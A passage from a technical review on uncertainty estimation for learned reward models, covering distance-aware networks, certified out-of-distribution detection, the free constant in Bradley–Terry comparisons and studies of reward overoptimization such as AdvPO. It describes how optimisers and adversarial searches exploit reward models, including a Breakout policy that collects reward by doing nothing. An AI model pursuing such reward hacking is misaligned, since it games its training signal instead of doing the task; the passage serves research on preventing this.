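| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

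Postels and colleagues conclude that single-network methods detect unfamiliar inputs well but detect errors poorly under gradual shift. The claim about unfamiliar inputs fits some methods much better than others. The best detector, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.921, used long pretraining that teaches a network to tell individual images apart. DDU was weak throughout. On a third set of images, STL10, the ensemble scored 0.875 and no single-network method exceeded 0.752. But nine of STL10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so it is debatable whether a model should treat these images as unfamiliar.

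The researchers then tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene. They trained the networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then gradually lowered the sun below the horizon and increased the rain. DDU's AUROC for detecting wrongly labelled pixels was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. SNGP scored 0.853 and the softmax network 0.854, so the two were practically equal in this test, although the paper describes SNGP as consistently better.

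They attribute DDU's results to features containing a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is right, so an unusual feature vector need not mean an error. The test is somewhat unfair to DDU, whose designers meant its density only for finding unfamiliar inputs. Even so, the simulator result is a reason to be cautious about subtracting a density penalty from a reward. An optimiser that improves a response step by step first passes through moderately shifted inputs, where the penalty might not track the errors.

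The researchers chose each method's regularization strength to minimize its loss on held-out familiar images. For DUQ this gave a gradient penalty of zero, so DUQ ran without its protection against feature collapse. In a separate test on rotated digits, a stronger penalty went with worse error detection (a correlation of −0.83). A developer who tunes a reward model on held-out comparisons could also turn off such a constraint, because one that matters only on unfamiliar inputs does little to lower the loss on familiar ones.

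### Constraints and priors

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, varied one component at a time in two methods. One was DUE. The other was the natural posterior network, or NatPN, which mixes a learned prediction q(x) with a fixed default q₀:

prediction(x) = (n₀q₀ + n(x)q(x)) / (n₀ + n(x))

Here n₀ is the weight of the default, and n(x) is proportional to the density of the training features at x. Where the density is low, the prediction approaches the default, a uniform distribution over the classes.

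A reward model could use the same formula, but a learned reward has no upper limit. Suppose the default is 0 and n₀ is 1. A familiar input with a learned reward of 5 and n(x) = 9 scores 4.5. An unfamiliar input with a learned reward of 10,000 and n(x) = 0.001 scores higher, at 9.99, even though the default has 99.9% of the weight. The score returns to the default only if the density falls faster than the learned reward rises.

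To test protections against feature collapse, Charpentier and colleagues compared unconstrained networks with networks that had residual connections, either alone or with a Lipschitz constraint. They measured detection of unfamiliar inputs and generalization, meaning accuracy on shifted versions of the training task. The constraints reduced collapse, mostly through the residual connections. Generalization got worse, while detection improved on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue.

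Coloured digits illustrate the trade-off. Colour doesn't help to identify the digits in the training set, so an unconstrained network can discard it and classify coloured digits as usual. A network that has to preserve colour in its features detects coloured digits as unusual, but also classifies them less accurately. Similarly, a constrained reward model might give a good answer a score closer to the default because its format is unusual.

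The choice of prior made little difference. With five kernels, DUE's average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets ranged from 0.757 to 0.762 for CIFAR-100, and from 0.585 to 0.591 for the tissue images. For NatPN, varying n₀ or the strength of a training term that favours uniform predictions did not consistently improve performance. A very strong term reduced it, especially when the labels contained little noise.

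This result counts less than it first seems to against a proposal that relies on the prior to keep reward maxima near the data, because all five kernels fade with distance and the researchers never changed the default itself. They also did not search for the inputs with the highest scores.

Changing the default can move the reward maximum without changing detection scores. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 2, raising the default from 0 to 3 moved the maximum farther from the data. The variance at every input stayed the same, so any AUROC computed from it would too. The choice of kernel can also affect the maximum much more than the detection score. One of the five was the Matérn-1/2, or exponential, kernel, whose AUROC on CIFAR-100 was within 0.005 of the radial-basis kernel's. Yet in the earlier example with 10,000 data points, it allowed a maximiser to lie more than twice as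 far from the data. The finding is therefore no reason to think that the prior is unimportant for reward maxima, and developers cannot use detection benchmarks to choose a prior.

### Larger datasets and pretrained features

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reimplemented 19 methods and tested 18 of them on ImageNet, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. The other method, DUQ, had memory and stability problems there. The unfamiliar inputs were ImageNet photographs with moderate corruptions, which reduced accuracy by 27%.

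DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The best method, Mahalanobis, also fits Gaussians to the features, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same kind and severity as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger. For detecting errors on ordinary test images, most methods were within 0.014 of the plain network.

These results are hard to reconcile with the high rating for DDU in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Some of the difference may come from the test images, since Mucsányi and colleagues used degraded pictures of familiar objects. When Kotelevskii and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 models on pictures with different content, DDU scored 0.896 on house numbers and 0.971 on smooth synthetic images. SNGP scored 0.862 on the house numbers but only 0.609 on the smooth images, with a spread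 of ±0.125 between training runs. SNGP's cosine features could explain the low score, because they can make inputs far from the training data look familiar, but so could poor tuning.

Results on small datasets are also a poor guide to results on large ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was at most 0.5 on nine of 13 tasks. As corruptions got stronger, error detection got worse on CIFAR-10 but stayed almost constant on ImageNet, even when accuracy there fell below 25%. Much of the evidence for distance-aware networks comes from CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, so its relevance to large reward models is uncertain.

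Pretraining can improve detection considerably, but the effect depends on the data used. In Charpentier and colleagues' tests, DUE with a ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.800 on CIFAR-100 without pretraining, 0.817 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself and 0.902 after pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining on only a tenth of CIFAR-100 lowered it to 0.724. The ImageNet figure may be slightly inflated, because the pictures in STL10, one of the five unfamiliar datasets, were taken from ImageNet.

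Recent work often adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network instead of retraining it. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) puts Gaussian processes at a network's activations. In a test with rotated inputs, the method's uncertainty rose with the angle, and at large angles its log loss was lower than that of most alternatives.

For a larger comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for satellite and aerial images on the frozen features of 16 encoders, nearly all of them pretrained. With ordinary linear heads, average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.15 under the heaviest simulated cloud, while confidence remained much too high. A Gaussian-process head with inducing points roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

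This is weak evidence for distance awareness. When accuracy has fallen to 0.15, almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration, and the higher error on clean images suggests that something besides the clouds affected the head's confidence. The head also had a linear kernel, so nothing makes its scores return to a default far from the data. Lehmann and colleagues had first tried a Matérn kernel, which does fade with distance, but it gave unstable results for several encoders.

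Their study suggests that pretrained features can also collapse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between an encoder's features for clean and corrupted images averaged about 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The satellite and aerial encoders' features changed less, but their classifiers lost just as much accuracy. On about 14% of test images, these classifiers were wrong and highly confident even though the features had changed by more than the median amount, compared with 6% for the encoders pretrained on photographs. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but very few such errors, so stability alone does not cause overconfidence.

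Large pretrained feature maps have therefore made distance constraints less necessary in ordinary detection tests. The constraints add little on harder datasets, and Kotelevskii and colleagues report that their kernel-based method works well without spectral normalization. But pretraining does not set a lower limit on the distance between two inputs' features. A proposal that needs a guarantee for every input an optimiser might find still needs such a limit or a substitute for it.

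### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Unlike most detection benchmarks, ImageNet-O consists of images selected to fool a model. Its creators looked for pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes and kept those that an ordinary ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. In Kotelevskii and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network's confidence had an AUROC of 0.282 on this dataset, far worse than guessing. An ensemble reached 0.519, DUQ 0.714, DDU 0.741 and SNGP 0.758. The distance-aware methods held up better, but the pictures had been selected to fool an ordinary network, whereas an optimiser searches for inputs that exploit the particular model it is maximising.

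Direct attacks need only tiny changes to an image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, started with a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes. A classifier trained to give low confidence on miscellaneous images did so for this one. The researchers then searched for a version that raised the confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier became overconfident, although the change was hardly visible.

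The same picture also fooled CCU, a classifier that includes density estimates for familiar and unfamiliar images. CCU's confidence provably becomes uniform far from the training data, much like that of a distance-aware network, but this guarantee did not protect it against small changes to an unfamiliar image close to the data.

Surviving known attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may exist. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published defences by adapting the attacks to them, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that the network's confidence stays at or below a limit for every input within a given distance of a starting point.

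Bitterwolf and colleagues compute certificates with interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2u − 3v, where u lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3. Its upper bound is 0.9, at u = 0.6 and v = 0.1, and its lower bound is −0.1, at u = 0.4 and v = 0.3. After ReLU, the interval passed to the next layer runs from 0 to 0.9. The intervals contain every value the units can take, but they can be much too wide, because the calculation combines extremes that two units may be unable to reach together.

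Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep the resulting limit on confidence low around miscellaneous images. For the chimpanzee image, their method guarantees that confidence stays below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel. A uniform prediction would give 10%. The method is restricted to fairly shallow networks, which reach about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it does not scale to ImageNet.

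Meinke and colleagues removed most of this cost by separating the two jobs. An unrestricted network predicts the class, and a small certified network estimates the probability p(x) that the input is familiar. The final prediction gives weight p(x) to the first network and the rest to a uniform distribution, which is the same mixture as in Liu and colleagues' minimax argument. With K classes, the confidence is at most

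1/K + p(x)(K − 1)/K

With ten classes, if the certificate limits p to 0.1 around an image, the confidence there is at most 0.19, whatever the larger network predicts. Far from the data, p falls towards zero as the small network's ReLU features grow, because all the weights in its last layer are negative.

A reward model could use p(x)s(x) + (1 − p(x))r₀, where s is the learned reward and r₀ is the default. If s never exceeds 10 and r₀ is 0, keeping p at or below 0.1 keeps the reward at or below 1. Without an upper limit on s, this formula has the same weakness as NatPN's.

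These certificates cover very little of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the region where every value is within 0.01 of the image's own takes up at most 0.02^3072 of the space, or about 10⁻⁵²¹⁹. Even 50 million such regions, one for each miscellaneous image in Bitterwolf and colleagues' training set, would cover less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. An interval calculation could in principle use the full range of every pixel to limit the score for all images, but for a deep network the limit would usually be too high to be useful.

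The certificates also apply only to inputs that were unfamiliar to begin with. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out manipulated versions of familiar images, to avoid losing accuracy on the original task. An optimiser that starts with ordinary responses and gradually alters them produces the kind of input they left out.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) presents another certificate, which works with any architecture and needs no extra training, but it too applies only within a certain Euclidean distance of each input. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified methods still do worse than networks trained on attacked examples when pixels may change by up to 8/255, a common standard in such tests. However, networks trained on attacked examples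 come with no guarantee.

### Average detection and the highest score

A detection score averages over a whole test set, so a rare failure barely changes it, but an optimiser can exploit a single failure. Suppose one unfamiliar input in a million gets low uncertainty and a very high reward. A test set of 10,000 unfamiliar inputs has about a 1% chance of containing such an input, which would lower the AUROC by at most 0.0001. A search through ten million unfamiliar inputs would find about ten and return the one with the highest reward. A gradient search could find such inputs with far fewer evaluations, as the attack on the chimpanzee picture did.

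AUROC also does not depend on the reward. A model may rank nearly all unfamiliar inputs correctly by uncertainty and still assign its highest reward to one of the exceptions. Conversely, a model that detects unfamiliar inputs poorly can have its maximum among the familiar ones. For example, its uncertainty could be the same everywhere while it gives every unfamiliar input a reward of 1 and familiar inputs rewards ranging from 0 to 10. To learn where a reward model's maximum lies, researchers have to search for it and examine the inputs they find.

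## Choosing a default for rewards learned from comparisons

A default keeps the reward maximum near the training data only if the default is lower than the best rewards there. When a reward model learns from ratings, a developer can check the default against the ratings in the dataset. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which don't include ratings.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

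The Bradley–Terry formula, σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) for answers A and B to a prompt x, depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose a second reward model adds some function of the prompt to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

Both answers gain the same amount, so C(x) cancels in the difference. The two models predict the same probability for every comparison and have the same training loss, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

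The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that if people compare a fixed set of items and the comparisons connect them all, a single condition, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero, fixes the constant that the comparisons leave free. In reward modelling, annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers comparing answers to different prompts, which would fix the differences between the prompts' constants but leave one overall constant free.

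The ambiguity is harmless in many uses. Rejection sampling picks the same answer to a prompt whatever C(x) is, and in reinforcement learning C(x) adds the same amount to the expected reward of every language model. But the ambiguity matters once unfamiliar answers receive a fixed default. In the table, two equivalent reward models both have a default of 0.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of familiar answer A | 2 | −1 |
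| Score of familiar answer B | 1 | −2 |
| Score of unfamiliar answer U | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that people prefer A to B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that people prefer A to U | 0.88 | 0.27 |

An optimiser would choose A under model 1 and U under model 2. The familiar scores are the same as in two earlier Gaussian-process examples, which comparisons cannot distinguish. The maximum was near the data when the rewards were 1 and 2, but away from the data when they were −2 and −1.

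### What a prior does with the constant

If a developer trains a Gaussian process directly on comparisons, the prior determines the constant. Suppose the data contain one pair whose scores should differ by Δ, and both answers have the same prior variance. The most probable scores are then m + Δ/2 and m − Δ/2, where m is the default, because shifting both scores up or down together would make them less probable under the prior without improving the fit. In the example, A would score 0.5, B would score −0.5, and U would score 0. This convention is reasonable, but it provides no information about how good U is.

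Lowering m does not make such a model more cautious. Its reward is m plus a function g with a prior mean of zero, and the comparisons depend only on g. Changing m from 0 to −10 therefore lowers every score by 10, for familiar and unfamiliar answers alike, and leaves the maximum where it was. DUE also cannot learn its default from comparisons, because they do not depend on it.

The free constant also affects uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a Bayesian linear head with this precision matrix and variance:

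H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

variance(z) = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is the prior precision. If a feature has the same value in both answers of every pair, it cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so the data never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry gradient for the score layer is proportional to the same difference, so the data don't train the weight either.

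This leftover variance can hide the uncertainty that a developer cares about. Suppose the uncertainty specific to each of two answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, and a shared feature adds a variance of 1 to both. The total standard deviations are then 1.005 and 1.118, so a penalty of two standard deviations separates the answers by only 0.23, instead of 0.8. Using the variance of the difference between the two answers' scores avoids this problem, because the shared part cancels.

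### Ways to fix the level

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the summed reward of each pair towards zero:

η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The penalty is meant to help combine several reward models, because the minimum or median of their scores means little if each model's scores are offset by a different constant. (The paper's formula adds the penalty to an objective that training maximises, so its sign should be negative.) For a single pair, the penalty does not conflict with the comparison, which constrains only the difference between the two rewards. But if people prefer A to B and B to C, the rewards for A and B and the rewards for B and C cannot both sum to zero, so training has to balance the penalty against the comparisons.

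*RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Without it, differing constants can make an ensemble look much more uncertain than it is. In Hugging Face's widely used training library, the centring term is off unless the developer sets a weight, and the *TRL documentation* gives 0.01 as an example.

After centring, a score of zero means roughly the average quality of the two training answers to that prompt. A default of zero is below the better answer's score, as the distance bound requires, but only by half the difference between the two. It may also be too high, because capable language models or people wrote most training answers, and an answer unlike any of them is probably worse than their average. The quality that zero represents also varies by prompt, since it is bad for a hard prompt if both training answers were bad but may be good for an easy one.

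Absolute ratings give the level directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers, then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, the model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training scored 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Training on ratings did not reduce accuracy in this test, but the ratings were coarser than the comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

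Training the ratings model further on weighted comparisons raised the score to 93.7. This second stage again leaves C(x) unconstrained, so a developer who relies on the level would have to check that it has not drifted.

Annotators can also supply an absolute reference point by rejecting every answer. Wang and colleagues offered the option "Neither response is valid" but excluded those judgements from training. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use them. In their model, the probability that an annotator chooses answer i is

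exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ))

where the 1 represents rejecting all the answers. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 are chosen 58% and 21% of the time, and annotators reject both 21% of the time. If both rewards are 3 lower, the rejection rate rises to 84%, although people still prefer the first answer to the second by the same odds. The data now determine the constant, and a reward of zero means that an answer is just acceptable for its prompt.

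Changing the share of rejections in the training data moves this zero point. If annotators reject everything in 20% of cases and a developer resamples the data to raise that share to 50%, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every learned reward falls by 1.39. If the default stayed fixed, unfamiliar answers would then score higher relative to familiar ones.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which each answer has both a mean reward and a variance that represents disagreement among people. Comparisons then leave the scale of the rewards undetermined as well as their level, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Two coarse labels per answer, showing whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold,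 determine both. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its mean is about 1 and its standard deviation about 2. The proof that these labels are enough covers only answers within the data distribution, so the developer must still choose a default for answers outside it.

A developer who expects unfamiliar answers to be bad can assign them a low value separately from training the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to predict both the rewards and the next tokens of the answers in its dataset. They call a token unsupported if its predicted probability is zero. During reinforcement learning, unsupported tokens get the lowest possible value, and supported tokens keep their usual estimates. Because this value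 is a minimum over all rewards, it is never above the familiar scores, whatever constants the model has learned.

To test the distinction, Dai and colleagues compared answers produced during reinforcement learning with answers from the initial language model, using a stronger reward model to judge which was better. The learned reward model was correct on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. The second figure is above chance, so the rule discards some useful information. The rule also gives the minimum value to a good answer that uses an unexpected word. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice the result depends on a cutoff.

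### An SNGP model that scores pairs

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the free constant by scoring answers in pairs. Their preference model p(x, A, B) takes a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and estimates the difference in reward between the answers. Its natural default is zero, which means a tie.

They argue that uncertainty is not well defined for a model that scores single answers. Even infinite data could not determine which of the equivalent reward functions training will return, so it is hard to choose a prior for them. The difference between two answers' rewards is unique wherever there are data. This is a good reason to measure uncertainty about differences, but doing so does not require a network that takes both answers as input, because a Gaussian process on single answers also gives a well-defined variance for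 the difference between two scores.

The preference model uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its feature map and an SNGP head with 4,096 random cosines. Xu and colleagues applied spectral normalization only to the linear layer in the last transformer block, with a bound of 1. The rest of the network is unconstrained, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve distances between inputs. The feature vector has as many entries as there are cosines, so the remote copies of training examples described earlier exist for this head too.

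The comparisons came from HelpSteer2-Preference, with 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. For most pairs, three to five annotators rated one response as anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements and removed pairs with strong disagreement or no overall preference. The dataset therefore contains no ties, so a prediction near zero does not come from examples labelled as equal.

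Xu and colleagues included each pair in both orders and gave strong preferences up to three times the weight of slight ones. They trained for two passes through the data and computed SNGP's variance in a third. The prediction p is the head's raw output g, shrunk by the mean-field formula with λ = 10 instead of π/8:

p = g/u, with u = √(1 + 10 · variance)

The raw difference in reward is divided by u, the measure of uncertainty, so a large u brings the prediction close to a tie. With the settings used, u would be about 100 without any data. No pair in either benchmark had a u above 10, and only about 2% exceeded 1.45. Dividing a raw difference of 2 by 1.45 lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.80. The benchmark pairs were therefore much too close to the training data for the default to take over.

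The SNGP model scored 79.3% on the validation pairs, and the same network with an ordinary linear head scored 80.1%, a difference of three pairs. On RewardBench, the SNGP model scored 87.3% and the ordinary one 87.7%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can recognise better content despite differences in style, they scored 68.0% and 68.7%.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues used the uncertainty to decide when to get a better label. If u exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers, and used its label instead. As a baseline, they sent it the same or nearly the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

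They also used the combined system to train a language model, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with four answers to each of 19,456 prompts. They tested the trained model on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged its answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. The table gives accuracy for the first two benchmarks and the win rate for Arena-Hard.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
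|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Arena-Hard | about 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| | about 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| | about 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Sending every pair to the judge gave 92.3% accuracy on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, sending only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved most of the possible gain. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but routing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy for the same time.

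These results show that u identifies pairs the preference model is likely to get wrong, but random selection is too weak a baseline to establish that distance awareness is the reason. A simpler rule, sending the pairs whose predicted difference is closest to zero, might have worked equally well.

The evidence from Arena-Hard is weaker. The language model won 24.5% of comparisons before training and 28.1% after training without the judge. The confidence intervals are about plus or minus two percentage points, which is more than most of the differences between the two kinds of routing. Random routing at the two lower rates did worse than no routing, although the judge is more accurate than the preference model. This suggests much of the variation is noise.

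Apart from the slight shrinkage from dividing by u, the system did not lower the reward of uncertain answers. If the judge preferred an unfamiliar answer, that answer received a reward 2 higher than the other answer's. Xu and colleagues also did not search for the answers that their preference model rated highest, so the experiment does not show where the model's ratings peak.

### A tie as the default in policy training

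Without the judge, a sufficiently unfamiliar answer would tie with every other answer. The consequences follow from the training formula, though Xu and colleagues did not test them. Their algorithm generates K answers to a prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its average predicted difference from the others:

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ p(x, yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of answers with negative ones. Suppose three familiar answers have true rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and a fourth is unfamiliar.

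| Answer | Against good | Against middling | Against poor | Against unfamiliar | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | – | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Middling | −2 | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | −4 | −2 | – | 0 | −2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The unfamiliar answer loses to the good familiar answer but beats the poor one. A model that scored single answers would give the unfamiliar answer the same advantage if it assigned it the average reward of the other three. The default therefore depends on the rewards of the other answers. If the language model improves until its familiar answers have rewards of 6, 8 and 10, the unfamiliar answer is treated as if its reward were 8, even if it is gibberish.

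A tie also does little to remove unfamiliar answers. Suppose a language model gives a good answer 30% of the time, a poor one 30% and an unfamiliar one 40%. Each small update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 plus a small multiple of its expected advantage. The good answer replaces the poor one and approaches 60%, but the unfamiliar answer stays at 40%. If the unfamiliar answer instead had a fixed reward halfway between those of the good and poor answers, it would eventually disappear too.

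If all the answers to a prompt are unfamiliar, every advantage is zero. The reward then no longer pushes the language model, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point. An ordinary reward model could instead keep rewarding further movement away from the data.

This protection requires the ties to be nearly exact. If there are only two possible answers and one has a predicted advantage of d, the best solution under a Kullback–Leibler penalty with weight β multiplies the original odds of that answer by exp(d/β). Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 148. Their single pass through the prompts may not have reached that solution, but longer training could amplify small errors this way.

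A model that scores pairs of answers has no single highest score, so the closest equivalent of a reward maximum is an answer that no other answer beats. If the model defaults to an exact tie whenever a pair includes an unfamiliar answer, then no answer beats an unfamiliar one. Every unfamiliar answer is therefore a maximum, along with the best familiar one, so a tie default does not confine the maxima to the training data.

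One remedy is to compare every answer with the same reference answer and use the predicted difference as its reward. *ResponseRank* describes this conversion from differences to single scores. Unfamiliar answers then tie with the reference, so the developer sets the default by choosing the reference. If the reference is the poor answer from the table, the good answer scores 4 and the unfamiliar one scores 0, so the good answer has the highest reward. If the good answer is the reference, both score 0. Choosing a poor reference therefore gives a low default without absolute ratings, but only if the training data contain enough comparisons between good and very poor answers. Otherwise the good answer may tie with the reference too.

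## What happens when an optimiser pursues a cautious reward model

A direct test of a distance-aware reward model would maximise its score and then measure the true reward of the highest-scoring inputs. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a radial-basis, DUE or exact Gaussian-process head. The SNGP preference model guided one pass of reinforcement learning, but Xu and colleagues did not track whether its scores diverged from a true reward during training.

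Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained a language model against an ordinary reward model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). They also recorded the uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a radial-basis kernel, fitted on the reward model's features for 2,000 random training examples. A larger "gold" reward model, which had also labelled the training data, stood in for the true reward. The Gaussian process's uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward grew.

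But the language model was trained to maximise the ordinary reward, so nothing in its training favoured answers that the Gaussian process wrongly treated as familiar. The remaining evidence is also indirect, because it concerns other kinds of caution.

### Searching for designs

Engineers who look for a material or a protein with the highest predicted value search the inputs directly, which puts more pressure on a learned score than choosing among a language model's answers. Conservative objective models, a method from 2021, make the score cautious during training. At each step, the algorithm takes some measured designs and alters them by gradient ascent to raise their predicted value. It then adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

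α × (average prediction for altered designs − average prediction for measured designs)

The penalty can freely lower the prediction for an altered design far from the data, because there are no measurements nearby to fit, but lowering a prediction near the data would worsen the fit.

Suppose a network's score includes the term 0.1z, where z is 0 in every measured design. Ordinary training does not change the weight of 0.1. With the penalty, gradient ascent raises z and the altered designs score higher than the measured ones, so training reduces the weight. A negative weight would rise in the same way, so the weight settles at zero. An optimiser then gains nothing by changing z, but the score does not fall towards a default as a Gaussian process's would. The penalty also protects only the region that the ascent steps reach during training, and a longer or different search may leave that region.

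Comparisons with Gaussian processes on the same design tasks provide little evidence about caution. The usual Gaussian-process baseline selects designs by expected improvement, which favours uncertain designs because they might turn out very good. A low score for this baseline is therefore not evidence against a method that subtracts the Gaussian process's uncertainty from its predictions.

A cautious score can help detect a policy that the average score overrates, as in a small example from the video game Breakout. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) presents a method that samples many reward functions compatible with people's comparisons of play. The researchers evaluated a policy that never released the ball and did nothing for 99,994 steps. Such a policy collects a large total if a learned reward is slightly positive at every step. Its average return over the sampled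 reward functions was high, but its fifth percentile was much lower than that of a poor policy that scored 2 points a game. The researchers wrote the do-nothing policy by hand, so the test does not show what a search for the policy with the best fifth percentile would find.

### A penalty built from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues' main method needs only the features that enter a reward model's head. If e is the feature vector of an answer, its uncertainty is

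U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over both answers of every training pair, λ is a small constant and b sets the strength of the penalty. Up to the factor b, this is the standard deviation of a Bayesian linear head.

U is a distance from the origin in feature space, with each feature scaled by how much it varies in the data. For example, with 20,000 training answers and two unrelated features, one typically 10 in size and the other 0.1, an answer with features (20, 0.1) has an uncertainty of 0.016b, and one with features (10, 2) has 0.142b. The second answer is nine times as uncertain, although it differs less from typical answers in absolute terms, because the data contain almost no values near 2 for the second feature.

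The penalty has the same weaknesses as linear heads, so the cautious score can still rise without limit, and the penalty shrinks as data accumulate. It is also too small for some weights that the data leave undetermined. Suppose a feature equals 1 in both answers of all 10,000 pairs. The comparisons give no information about its weight, but the feature still adds 20,000 to M. Even when its value is 2, it therefore adds only about 0.014b to the uncertainty. If M were built from the differences between paired answers, the feature would add 2b for λ = 1.

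One way to use U is to subtract it from each answer's reward. Zhang and colleagues prefer AdvPO, which trains the language model to do well under the worst head weights within a region around the learned ones. The penalty then depends on how the average feature vector of the language model's answers differs from that of a set of reference answers. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising answers one by one.

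Averaging can also hide unusual answers, so AdvPO doesn't keep individual answers near the data. If half the answers shift a feature by +3 and half by −3, the average does not move and AdvPO imposes no penalty. A penalty on each answer would count a shift of 3 every time.

In a first test with the gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the training pairs and removed the Kullback–Leibler penalty to provoke overoptimization. Under plain PPO, the learned reward kept climbing while the gold reward eventually fell. Under AdvPO, the gold reward remained high and the language model stayed closer to its starting point.

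They then trained on real human preferences for dialogue and for summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and people decided the cases where the two results conflicted. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

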